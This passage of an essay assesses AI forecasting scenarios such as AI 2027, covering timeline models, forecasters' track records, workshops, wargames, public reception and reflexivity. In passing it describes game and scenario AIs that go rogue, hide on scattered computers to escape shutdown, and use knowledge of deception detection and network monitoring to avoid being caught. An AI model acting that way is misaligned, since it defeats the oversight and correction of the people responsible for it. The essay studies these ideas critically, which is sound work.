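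That last claim is plausible, but a model also affects how much readers trust the intuition. Someone who sees thousands of simulated futures will reasonably assume that the results come mostly from data. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project added a disclaimer to its *Timelines Forecast* (2025) that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. The forecast had always shown a lot of uncertainty. Its three overall medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of the ranges extended beyond 2050. Readers could still much too easily mistake the calculation for independent evidence, especially as the team had chosen 2027 before building the model.

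The critique does not show that superhuman coders in 2027 are impossible, and titotal didn't claim that it did. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third-party response, praises the technical work but argues that titotal is far too confident about its philosophical implications. Rejecting the model leaves an official without a reliable date, but it doesn't give her a reason to assume that she has plenty of time.

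The team replaced the model at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project reported that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. FutureSearch reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, after METR's horizon began doubling about every four months and new coding agents impressed them.

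By August they had added two other ways to estimate when AI would reach the level of an Automated Coder. At that level, a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method they prefer takes the number of times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028.

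This curve has no built-in date at which it becomes infinite, and changing the starting value visibly changes the result. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today, and with that figure the same calculation gives 44 months. But the evidence for today's speed-up is poor, since METR's study found between 1.04 and 1.2 while Anthropic's staff estimated 4. One reader also asked why any speed-up should show that a company could do without its programmers, since a tool can make people twenty times faster and still be useless without them.

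The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. This is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the speed-up method before choosing his inputs.

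The team also clarified in August that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. That makes the forecasts more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, but harder to score. If coding is not fully automated by 2030 and a major new law has passed in the meantime, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about whether the law was the reason.

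### How far a track record can be trusted

Both scenarios get attention partly because Kokotajlo has been right before. When Kokotajlo and Lifland launched AI 2027, they introduced him by saying that his earlier predictions had held up well. That is relevant, but people would have heard much less about the 2021 essay if it had failed. Suppose 20 people write scenarios and each has a 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88% (one minus 0.9 to the power of 20), and people will later read the one that did. Kokotajlo's specific successes on chatbots and chip controls make luck an unlikely explanation for his whole record, but they are stronger evidence about him than about his method. A better test of the method would be to grade every dated story from the 2021 vignettes workshop, including the forgotten ones.

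More outside graders would also help. AI 2027's authors did both of its main gradings, and FutureSearch, which saw an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and real events, had contributed to the original forecast. The authors published their numbers and reported unflattering results, so there is no sign of bad faith. But they alone decided how to average the predictions, which ones to drop and whether a description was close enough to events, and these choices could change the estimated pace by 20 percentage points or more.

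*Situational Awareness*, a prominent essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, also predicted AGI by 2027 and has a similar record. *How did Leo do* (2026) used an AI model to check its main claims. One reader of the results thought Aschenbrenner had done well for such specific predictions, except perhaps on the race with China. If he was wrong about the race, *AI 2027* made the same mistake, and a reader who treated the two forecasts as independent would have wrongly taken their agreement as extra evidence.

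A high proportion of correct claims can also hide the error that matters. In a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes Alexander's review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The forecast was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But it assumed training methods would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%, and that error was enough to ruin its estimate of when advanced AI would arrive.

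AI 2027's equivalent is the feedback loop in AI research, which the scenario's timeline has barely reached. Nearly all the claims graded so far come from the period its authors thought they could predict. Revenue and benchmark scores can't show whether research will accelerate fiftyfold. Another commenter points out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

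Measuring the pace makes it even harder to recognise when the scenario has clearly failed. If takeoff hasn't begun by 2028, the team can say that the story is on track at 60% speed, and by 2030 they could say the same at 35%. Kokotajlo does check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but he gives no threshold for this. The team could set one now by naming the pace or missing event that would lead them to give up the scenario instead of adjusting its dates again.

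## What workshops, tabletop exercises and networks show about expert communities

People who didn't work on AI 2027 can also look for its weak points. Researchers write scenarios at workshops, play them out as games and criticise one another's drafts. Participants usually speak well of these events, and some good ideas have come out of them. But attendees often know one another already, so it is hard to tell how much their agreement is worth.

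### Writing in company

Before the 75-minute template existed, Lifland helped run a longer workshop. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. Groups of three then read, discussed and revised their scenarios, and a third session left time for open discussion.

Forecasting questions guided the groups. A reader had to say when she would expect superintelligence if she had seen another participant's scenario come true up to a given stage. Similar questions covered the chance that humanity loses power and the chance of a good future.

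The answers help two people find where they disagree. Suppose a reader's median forecast for superintelligence is 2040. If the first two stages of a colleague's scenario came true, she would keep that date, but if the third did too, with AI running most of a company's experiments in 2029, she would move it to 2032. The two should then discuss whether the third stage will happen, because she largely accepts what would follow from it. If even the fourth stage would barely change her median, they would need to discuss what such an AI could do.

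Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Lifland thought the event was useful mostly because it got people to do something they had already wanted to do. He is probably right, and this limits what the survey can show, because people who have been meaning to write a scenario tend to be pleased once they have, even if it hasn't improved their judgement.

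Romeo Dean, later a co-author of AI 2027, helped run a version for a student AI safety group. The students read and talked for two hours, then alternated between silent writing and small-group discussion for another four. The organisers dropped the questions about superintelligence and doom, and thought this made the event better. They added questions about how well AI would do on seven benchmarks by 31 January 2025, but these were too much for the time available. In hindsight, they would have used about three benchmarks or allowed much more time.

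The students lost a good way of finding their disagreements but gained predictions they could soon check against events. If they had also predicted the same events before they started writing, the organisers could have compared both sets of predictions with the results to see whether accuracy improved, which a feedback form can't show.

Kokotajlo's wall of printed scenarios, arranged by speed, also showed how much the participants disagreed. He told jasmi.news that he can't post the scenarios because the participants met under Chatham House rules, which protect the identity of speakers. Six people from Lifland's workshop did share theirs, three of them anonymously. Organisers could publish only the dates from such a wall, which would show outsiders how many years the group's expectations spanned.

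### Two games about the race to advanced AI

The AI Futures Project designed its tabletop exercise for 8 to 14 people to play over four hours. The game starts in April 2027 of the team's scenario, and the roles include governments, companies and AI safety researchers.

One participant plays the AI. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who reviewed AI 2027, describes playing this role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's goals. The possible results included the goals its developers intended, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on.

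The team have run the exercise more than 30 times. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments react so slowly that the leading company ends up in charge. Every game has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war.

Intelligence Rising is an older game on the same subject. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it to help decision-makers stress-test their assumptions, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people at a table with cards and dice, usually in four teams representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game lasts four to five hours. The designers also made an online version,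 but find that people playing from home lose interest or start answering emails.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), the game's developers draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours. The lessons come from the three facilitators who ran the games, not from a survey of the players.

In the game, technology companies generally end up racing, and they often talk to governments about safety while giving it a low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Misinformation, bias and other problems appear well before AI becomes very powerful. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race also depends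 heavily on who holds power in the United States. The developers emphasise that games can still take very different paths.

### Why the same outcomes recur

All 30 AI Futures games included a cyberattack, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the games were independent samples of the future. An event with a 90% chance would occur in all 30 independent samples only about 4% of the time, so the true chance would probably be higher than 90%. The games, however, all start just after China has stolen an American AI, with superintelligence about nine months away, so cyberattacks and superintelligence are close to being premises. Similarly, how often the AI has bad goals depends mainly on the odds the designers gave the dice.

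Changing one role can reverse the ending. A participant who played two versions of the exercise found that humans won easily in the first and AI won easily in the second. In the first, the American government was much more competent and worried about AI than the players expected it to be in reality, and it led an international pause. In the second, China was the unusually competent and worried government, and everyone else behaved normally. China could not offer enough to the American government, which was ahead and did not fear losing control, and even Brazil would not support China's proposal. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal.

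Two games are too few to separate the effect of the role from the skill of the players. They still suggest that *Plan A* depends specifically on America being wise, since a wise China had much less power to bring about a pause.

Facilitators influence the result whenever they decide whether a plan works. After an AI Futures game, one player wished for a faithful simulation of how the world would respond to creative strategies, which a game master making hurried decisions can't provide. The same player had also tried a similar 90-minute game and thought it might have taught about as much as the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours.

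Sometimes the players decide who has won. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in Washington, based on AI 2027, with famous AI thinkers and current or former senior officials. The AI went rogue openly, and the players responded by unplugging all the servers worldwide. By the time they had finished, a few months later, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, so they had lost. That judgement may be correct, but the game did not test it, because the players settled the outcome using beliefs they already held about what a superintelligence could do.

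Games may exaggerate the risk of war, because nobody dies when a player invades Taiwan and bold moves are tempting when the game ends in an hour. They may also make the AI too weak. Adler points out that the plans he made as the AI were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. By contrast, AI systems may have been too strong in the games where China or America was unusually wise. They could gain great influence through persuasion early on, and the participant who described these games doubted that real AI systems would be so persuasive.

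The facilitators who ran the Intelligence Rising games also identified the patterns in them. Gruetzemacher hopes to show the game to officials in the Trump administration to help them realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. He may well be right, but if a game's creator already believes this, players ending up in a dangerous race is only weak evidence that real companies and governments will do the same.

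Two separately designed games that both produce races are somewhat more persuasive than one, but both start by dividing people into a few rival companies and governments, which makes the agreement less persuasive. A better check would be to change that assumption and see whether the race disappears.

Games are much better at raising possibilities, such as the lie detectors that made a treaty easier to verify in one of Kokotajlo's games. In the game with a wise China, missile strikes destroyed many data centres and made Taiwan more important. Suppose the world's AI computing power equals 50 months of Taiwanese chip production, so that each new month adds 2%. If strikes destroy four-fifths of that computing power, each new month adds 10% to what remains. A planner can use that reasoning without believing that the strikes are likely.

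### People who read one another's drafts

Workshops and games last a few hours, but some scenario writers stay in contact for much longer. Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took part while writing its five scenarios, meeting regularly with researchers from civil society organisations to share ideas and criticise one another's work.

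These writers also review each other's work outside the network. Daan Juijn reviewed AI 2027 and co-wrote CFG's scenarios, which Kokotajlo and Lifland reviewed in turn. Zershaaneh Qureshi of Convergence Analysis reviewed both projects.

CFG says its expert group has 20 members, but its published list has only 18 names. Ten of the 18 come from four organisations: three are CFG senior fellows, three work at a Canadian think tank, two work at the AI Futures Project, and two work or used to work at Convergence Analysis. CFG acknowledges that some perspectives may still be underrepresented, and that the time required kept some key experts from taking part fully. A demanding review process tends to favour people who already work on AI scenarios, because they can most easily justify the time.

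Such reviewers are still valuable because they know the subject well enough to notice when a story leaves out a chip shortage or gets Chinese policy wrong. They also persuaded CFG that an arms race need not end in open conflict. But they are less likely to object to an assumption that everyone in the group made years ago.

### What participants did next

Several people went on to write more. David Abecassis, who gave the AI 2027 team early ideas and feedback, wrote an alternative branch of the scenario. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed AI 2027 and then co-wrote *Plan A*. Dean ran a student workshop and later co-wrote AI 2027. But they were all already interested in the future of AI, and they might have done similar work without these events.

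The games have also spread to animal advocates. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how advocates ran the AI 2027 exercise once to learn its mechanics, then wrote a scenario about animal welfare. For a later game in Warsaw, they chose players who might influence the animal movement's direction. The players took roles that matched their expertise, in government, an AI company, a meat producer or elsewhere, and negotiated for three hours.

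Someone who had played Intelligence Rising with student and effective altruism groups designed *AGI development role playing game*, for 8 to 20 players. Its four teams have secret goals and weaknesses, and each of its five rounds covers three years. The new game is a lasting effect of Intelligence Rising, since people rarely spend days adapting a game they thought was useless. When games are adapted this way, a new game's results may partly reflect assumptions copied from the older one.

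Adler's title is a first-hand report that a game changed one researcher's thinking. Evidence that games have changed careers, research plans or policies is much harder to find. In 2024 Intelligence Rising's developers still described an evaluation of its effect on participants as forthcoming. They could learn a lot by asking players, a year after a game, to name one decision they had made differently because of it, and then checking whether they had made it.

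### How narrow the circle is

A sceptic could object that these events gather people who already fear advanced AI, let them confirm one another's fears, and then present the result as expert opinion. The figures in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* support the first of these claims. Facilitators found players largely by word of mouth, and the game's developers acknowledge that most players came from circles interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Only five games took place at conferences, among people who had not met before. Almost half of the games were in Britain.

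There is less evidence that participants confirm one another's views. The closest evidence comes from a public event about AI risk at Harvard, which was not a scenario exercise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI was already 50.5% when they arrived, and it rose to 56.9%. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%.

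The audience may have heard good arguments, but without a comparison group the survey can't show whether their new estimates were better. Tracking changes in estimates over many events could distinguish learning from mutual confirmation. Someone who can predict that an event will raise her estimate should raise it before she goes. If people are learning, their changes should therefore average about zero over many events, with some people leaving less worried than they came. Organisers of scenario exercises could easily test this by asking every participant for an estimate before and after each event.

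People in this circle do disagree. Kokotajlo's team invited comments from Gary Marcus, who later attacked the scenario in public. After the game in which China was unusually wise, a reader objected that real AI systems would have thousands or millions of separate goals, because their users would give them different instructions. A participant replied that the game had allowed for this, but that the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the computing power. This is a serious argument about how AI will develop, but both sides assume that AI will be powerful enough for the answer to matter.

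Inviting sceptics to comment on a draft gives them limited influence, because the writers still decide what to change. The designers of a game could let a sceptic control the rules. Someone with Marcus's doubts could set the starting position, make the AI unreliable at choosing experiments and decide which of its plans succeed. If the same players still ended up in a race that nobody could stop, it would be harder to dismiss the result as the product of a group that expected it. Sun, who hosts jasmi.news, proposed involving a wider group instead, through a half-day workshop in San Francisco for people from a range of backgrounds. It would have required no particular expertise, and participants could have written about a single subject, such as jobs, if a whole future was too much.

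## What scenarios have done for public discussion

Even a large workshop brings only a few dozen people into the discussion, while a published scenario can reach a million. But it may not benefit the people it reaches. Some will misunderstand it, and others will understand it without changing their attitudes or behaviour. Someone could read all of AI 2027, believe that its authors were sure about 2027, worry more about AI for a week and never mention it to anyone. She would count towards the scenario's reach and, briefly, its effect on attitudes, but it would not have improved her understanding or led her to act.

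### How many people scenarios reach

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that the AI 2027 site had almost a million visitors within a few weeks and that 166,000 people watched the podcast interview released with it. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and appeared on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast, and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for another podcast, said that video adaptations had millions of views.

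A visit doesn't mean that someone read the scenario. If one visitor in ten finished it, it had about 100,000 readers in those weeks. Far more people may know the story from a video. The video's maker had good reasons to include the bioweapon and leave out the footnotes. Many visitors were probably already interested in AI. One reader told the team about sharing AI 2027 with a lot of people because it matched the reader's own thinking over the previous two years.

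A flat national poll doesn't show that AI 2027 left its readers unmoved, because there were too few of them to change the result detectably. Even if its million visitors had all been different American adults, they would have made up only about 0.4% of American adults. The scenario predicts that 4% of Americans will name AI in 2027 when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues defended this low figure partly by pointing out that only 1% had recently named climate change. If all the visitors had started to name AI, the result would have risen by about 0.4 percentage points, which an ordinary poll can't detect.

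Press coverage is an even looser measure, because a hostile article spreads a scenario as much as a friendly one does. Semafor helped publicise *AI 2040* while comparing its politics to a fairy tale.

### What 32 people made of the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science asked members of the public about its 2023 scenarios. The 32 participants, recruited in three places by the research company Thinks, had varied backgrounds and opinions on AI. Each attended two workshops. In the first, held in person, they discussed summaries of the five scenarios. In the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' findings from the first, then decided which risks and opportunities mattered most and who should act on them.

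The participants put safety first. They were willing to accept less capable AI in return, though they didn't want AI so weak that it brought no real benefits. They feared mass unemployment, an unfair division of the gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and human contact. The five futures prompted different reactions:

| Scenario | Main worry | What they welcomed | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
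| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Serious accidents and misuse | Big advances, for example in medicine | Largely |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Job losses and inequality | Easier, more efficient work | They saw it as inevitable |
| AI "Wild West" | Fraud and large-scale misuse | Help with chores and health monitoring | Somewhat, if government regulates badly |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Loss of human autonomy | AI assistants, safer driverless cars | Opinions differed |
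| AI Disappoints | Wasted resources | Avoiding the dangers of the other four | Opinions differed |

The group liked "AI Disappoints" best, because society and jobs would still be there. In that scenario, investors lose interest and AI does little for Britain's weak productivity. So an official who assumed that the public wanted faster progress would have been wrong about this group.

The participants wanted the government to regulate and monitor AI companies, stop companies from making workers redundant, and use taxes to pay for retraining. They thought schools and universities should prepare people for AI, and that individuals had a responsibility to learn about it themselves. But the "Wild West" scenario left them feeling powerless over how companies and governments would develop the technology.

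The office had deliberately left out any largely benign future, and it acknowledges that this probably made risks easier for participants to discuss than opportunities. Facilitators repeatedly reminded participants of the omission. Participants had also expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios, so the scenarios can't be the only reason for their fears. However, no comparison group discussed AI without the scenarios, and 32 people can't represent a country. The office says a larger exercise is needed.

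The workshops are better evidence of understanding than a visitor count, which doesn't measure it. After a few hours, people without special knowledge could compare five futures, explain which they preferred and say what they wanted from government.

### Experiments on attitudes to AI

In Hou, Hao and colleagues' *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a group of 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

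Those figures show how strong the evidence is, not how much people's views changed. Part of the shift on safety testing may come from the questions, because Hou and colleagues asked different ones before and after the reading and didn't vary which set came first. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed views about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in most superintelligence scenarios. It favoured little or no change in overall views on whether AI would replace human workers.

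The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, either with or without language that made it sound human. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI 2027 persuades readers merely by describing its AIs as if they were people, although an explanatory article is very different from a story with an AI that lies.

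One experiment did use a passage from a superintelligence forecast. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts: a vivid extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an argument about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, including one that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

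The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant difference between the texts. They found Russell's argument the most convincing of the readings. Field takes the lack of a significant effect as a sign that experts hold coherent worldviews that are hard to shift.

That may be true, but the study was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With equal groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put the average reader of one text ahead of about 80% of the readers of the other, which is unlikely for a passage that takes less than five minutes to read. Vivid scenarios could have a smaller but still important effect that this study would usually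 miss.

For comparison, *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports effects of up to 0.67 standard deviations from a much more personal kind of scenario. An AI system supplied the structure and physical details of a possible future, and the participants added their own perspective and emotions. The topics were public funding for science and the cybersecurity of satellites. The researchers compared these scenarios with an ordinary written vignette and with a placebo:

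| Topic | Effect compared with vignette | Effect compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 0.54 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 moves the average person past about 71% of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.16 moves them past about 56%. The gap may be because people had already made up their minds about science funding. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, but only 0.7% of the variation in attitudes to satellites.

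If that explanation is right, scenarios about superintelligence should do more to change the attitudes of people who have never thought about it than those of Field's experts. But AI 2027 is about a company, a president and a committee, and its readers don't help to write it. That makes it more like the vignette than the personalised scenario, so these figures may overstate how much it can change attitudes.

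Plain argument can also change attitudes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a Harvard audience's average estimate of existential risk rose by about six points after a book talk. Comparing readers of a scenario with readers of a plain summary would show what the story adds, especially if researchers questioned both groups again a month later.

### What readers understood

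Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that some people read the scenario as a statement of what will happen, though most seem not to. He hears mainly from people interested enough to contact him, and those who only saw a headline could easily have a different impression. *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, appeared the day after the scenario and quotes him predicting that AIs will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Readers could not tell from that quotation that his median estimate was later. The team published a clarifying note more than seven months after the scenario came out, long after most of its first million visitors had seen it.

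A researcher could easily measure this kind of understanding by asking readers how likely the authors thought AGI was by the end of 2027, then comparing the answers with the authors' actual estimate.

The clearest evidence that scenarios improve understanding comes from arguments between specialists. Steve Newman, a blogger, noticed that AI 2027's takeoff forecast compresses about a hundred years of research without AI help into roughly one. He applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit the speed of the whole. If 5% of the research can't be sped up, that part alone takes five years, however fast the AIs do the rest.

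Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than the best humans at every research task would leave no slow tasks for humans to do. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was a much more serious objection. The exchange turned Newman's general doubt about bottlenecks into a narrower question that researchers can study: how much more an excellent researcher can learn from the same computing power.

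Wei Dai, a computer scientist, found a weak point in the slowdown ending. He asked why the AI that is about to be caught doesn't defend itself, since it knows how its developers detect deception and can read the company's network traffic. Kokotajlo thought this was a good objection and suggested that the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or that the committee might make its decision where the AI couldn't see it. Readers would have struggled to raise this objection to a general claim that developers might catch a deceptive AI, because the objection depends on who knows what at a particular moment.

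Newman, Greenblatt and Dai already knew the subject well, which many AI experts do not. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things such as power and self-preservation. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but people who are already worried may also read more about the danger. A scenario could introduce the idea to sceptical experts, and a short test before and after reading would show whether they had learned it.

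### Telling citation from cause

AI 2027 clearly led Yitzi to write *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, sceptics to make bets with the team, and about 15 people to enter the team's contest. These are small effects on people who were already interested.

It is much harder to show that a scenario caused a policy. If a senator introduced a bill in January to license AI companies, read a scenario in April and quoted it at a hearing in May, the quotation would show that she had read the scenario and found it useful for persuading others. But the scenario couldn't have caused the bill, because she introduced the bill before she read the scenario.

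Her drafts would be better evidence. Suppose the June version has a new clause requiring companies to report AI systems they use only internally, and her staff say they added it after reading how OpenBrain kept its best models secret. Then the scenario probably changed the bill, unless a lobbyist had already suggested the same clause. Anyone who wants to claim that a scenario influenced a law should look for changes like this, not just count how often politicians mention the title.

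The British departments that test policies against their government's scenarios could apply the same check to their own drafts.

### The complaint that AI 2027 hides human choice

A change in attitude can also make action less likely. In the podcast conversation *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, told Jessica about a friend in AI safety who had found AI 2027 depressing and discouraging. Huang's main objection is that the scenario makes the future seem like something that happens to people. She would have preferred the team to say what they had found was driving AI progress and how people could change its direction.

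She also finds the story's picture of decisions too tidy. In the story, companies replace workers with AI almost as soon as it is good enough, although real employers have doubts and habits that slow them down. Cooperation between countries plays little part in the good outcome. Humanity's future depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six, so two members' votes decide it.

The vote may be the least fair thing to criticize. If AI companies are concentrating power in very few hands, a story in which two people decide everything is an accurate warning, and spreading the decision more widely would make it less accurate. But Huang is right that the vote comes late and that readers can easily miss the choices before it. The team could point out those choices in margin notes without changing the story's events. When China steals the American model, for example, a note could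 identify who could have ordered better security, by what date, and at what cost.

Huang also objects to how the authors used their credentials, which she thinks make the near future seem inevitable to people who haven't thought much about AI. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander introduced Lifland as a superforecaster ranked first in a forecasting initiative at RAND, and mentioned that OpenAI had hired Kokotajlo a year after his 2021 essay. Such credentials are a good reason to take the team's forecasts of revenue or benchmark scores seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust the second half of the story, because nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence. Readers who can't judge the arguments themselves need credentials most and are the least likely to notice this limit.

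Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI doesn't make him fully independent of it. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a commenter defends him by pointing out that he left over safety. The reply is that his departure shows one serious disagreement with the company, but he may still share most of its other assumptions.

Jessica's doubts come from competitive debating at school. Both teams would build chains of events, support every link with research, and conclude that everyone would die, one side if a law passed and the other if it didn't. So she finds it hard to take such chains seriously, however many sources they have. Her experience is a good reason to check how strong each link is, but it doesn't show that any particular link in AI 2027 is weak.

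### Whether scenarios mix evidence with advocacy

Another critic, whose argument Sun summarises on jasmi.news, thinks that scenarios and expert surveys confuse empirical research with advocacy because their makers always frame them to advance their own goals. AI 2027 denies this in a footnote, which says that its writers hope the events they depict do not happen.

Their denial is believable but doesn't fully answer the charge, because framing can influence readers whatever the writer intended. The Government Office for Science told participants that it had left out benign futures, but risks still overshadowed opportunities in their discussions. Readers therefore have reason to ask what a scenario omits, as well as whether its authors are sincere.

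But "always" is too strong if it means that a scenario can't also be evidence. AI 2027's forecast of $18 billion in revenue was close to the real figure, and it would have been just as close if the authors had written it to frighten people. The charge is strongest against claims that nobody can check yet, such as predictions of what governments will do when they learn an AI has been lying.

### Branches, rivals and claims that can fail

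When Huang first made her criticisms in public, Kokotajlo replied, by her account, that the team would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and that people would understand them better once they had seen where events were heading by default. He also wanted a broad public conversation, because he didn't trust a few powerful people to solve the problem quietly. Huang asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together.

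The team's recommendations, *AI 2040*, came out 15 months after AI 2027. That delay supports Huang's objection, since many of the first million visitors probably never came back to read about a solution. But if the team had held AI 2027 back until July 2026, readers would have lost more than a year of warning, and its predictions for 2025 would have come too late to be tested. A one-page list of the most important decisions, published in April 2025, would have met much of her objection and taken little work.

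Publishing more branches would also help. Jessica suggested something like a choose-your-own-adventure book, which would show readers how different actions lead to different futures. Kokotajlo told Sun in an interview that the team were working on two more branches, which would have given AI 2027 four endings, and that he hoped other people would write their own. The weak response to his contest shows that inviting people to write rival scenarios isn't enough to get good ones.

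His other defence is that claims with dates let readers find out who was wrong. The bets were meant to make this more concrete, but the team found that most offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They would prefer bets on what would follow if one happened, which would test more of the story.

How much confidence a bet shows depends on its terms. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet the AI 2027 team that their scenario will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. According to the published terms, the team will win $800 in April 2028 if he is wrong and lose $100 if he is right. They would break even with a one-in-nine chance of winning, so accepting the bet didn't require much confidence. Yet the colleague who announced it thought the terms favored Kulveit. Either that colleague put the team's chance of winning below one in nine, or the announcement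 states the terms backwards.

Jessica and Huang softened somewhat by the end of their conversation. Jessica thought AI 2027 might be better than a prediction market because it at least describes a path, while a market gives a probability without explanation. Huang agreed that forecasts can be valuable, especially for narrow, well-defined events such as elections.

Sun doubts many of AI 2027's predictions but likes the format and the conversation it started. Jessica had compared the scenario to a climate scientist writing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and doing nothing more. Sun answers that the novel was awesome and she is glad it exists. She argues that plenty of people already write policy reports, and that new styles can shock readers into considering more possibilities. She also thinks it takes courage to publish dates that other people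 can prove wrong.

Sun accepts that popular work will sometimes be mistaken, and cites Cunningham's law, which says that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. AI 2027 is a good example, since its timelines model was audited far more carefully than an obscure paper's would have been. But people who saw the mistake may not see the correction. Sun's suggestion of a live sidebar on the AI 2027 site would help with that. Beside the story, it would list each piece of new evidence that changed the authors' minds, such as METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

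## How a published scenario can change what it describes

A published forecast can change the events it describes, an effect called reflexivity. Some readers of a scenario run AI companies, invest in them or advise governments, and their actions can make the story more or less likely to come true. AI developers also train language models on web text, which includes stories about AI. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call reflexivity an often-overlooked feature of forecasting. They point out that optimistic forecasts of AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed progress up, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent.

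A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose a scenario describes spies stealing an AI model through a badly guarded data centre. A company that reads it may hire more guards, but a spy may learn from the same scenario where to look.

### Why accuracy becomes harder to judge

Suppose the theft has a 40% chance of happening if nobody publishes a warning, and publishing that estimate halves the chance. If a forecaster issues ten such warnings, about two will come true, and she will look alarmist even though her estimates were right for a world without the warnings. If publication instead raises the chance to 60%, about six will come true, and she will get credit for predicting thefts she helped cause.

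If she knew exactly how readers would respond, she could publish a number that stayed true. For example, if the real chance starts at 40% and falls by one point for every two points in the published figure, she should publish about 27%, because 40 minus half of 27 is about 27. In practice nobody knows the response that precisely, and a story that only describes a theft has no number to adjust.

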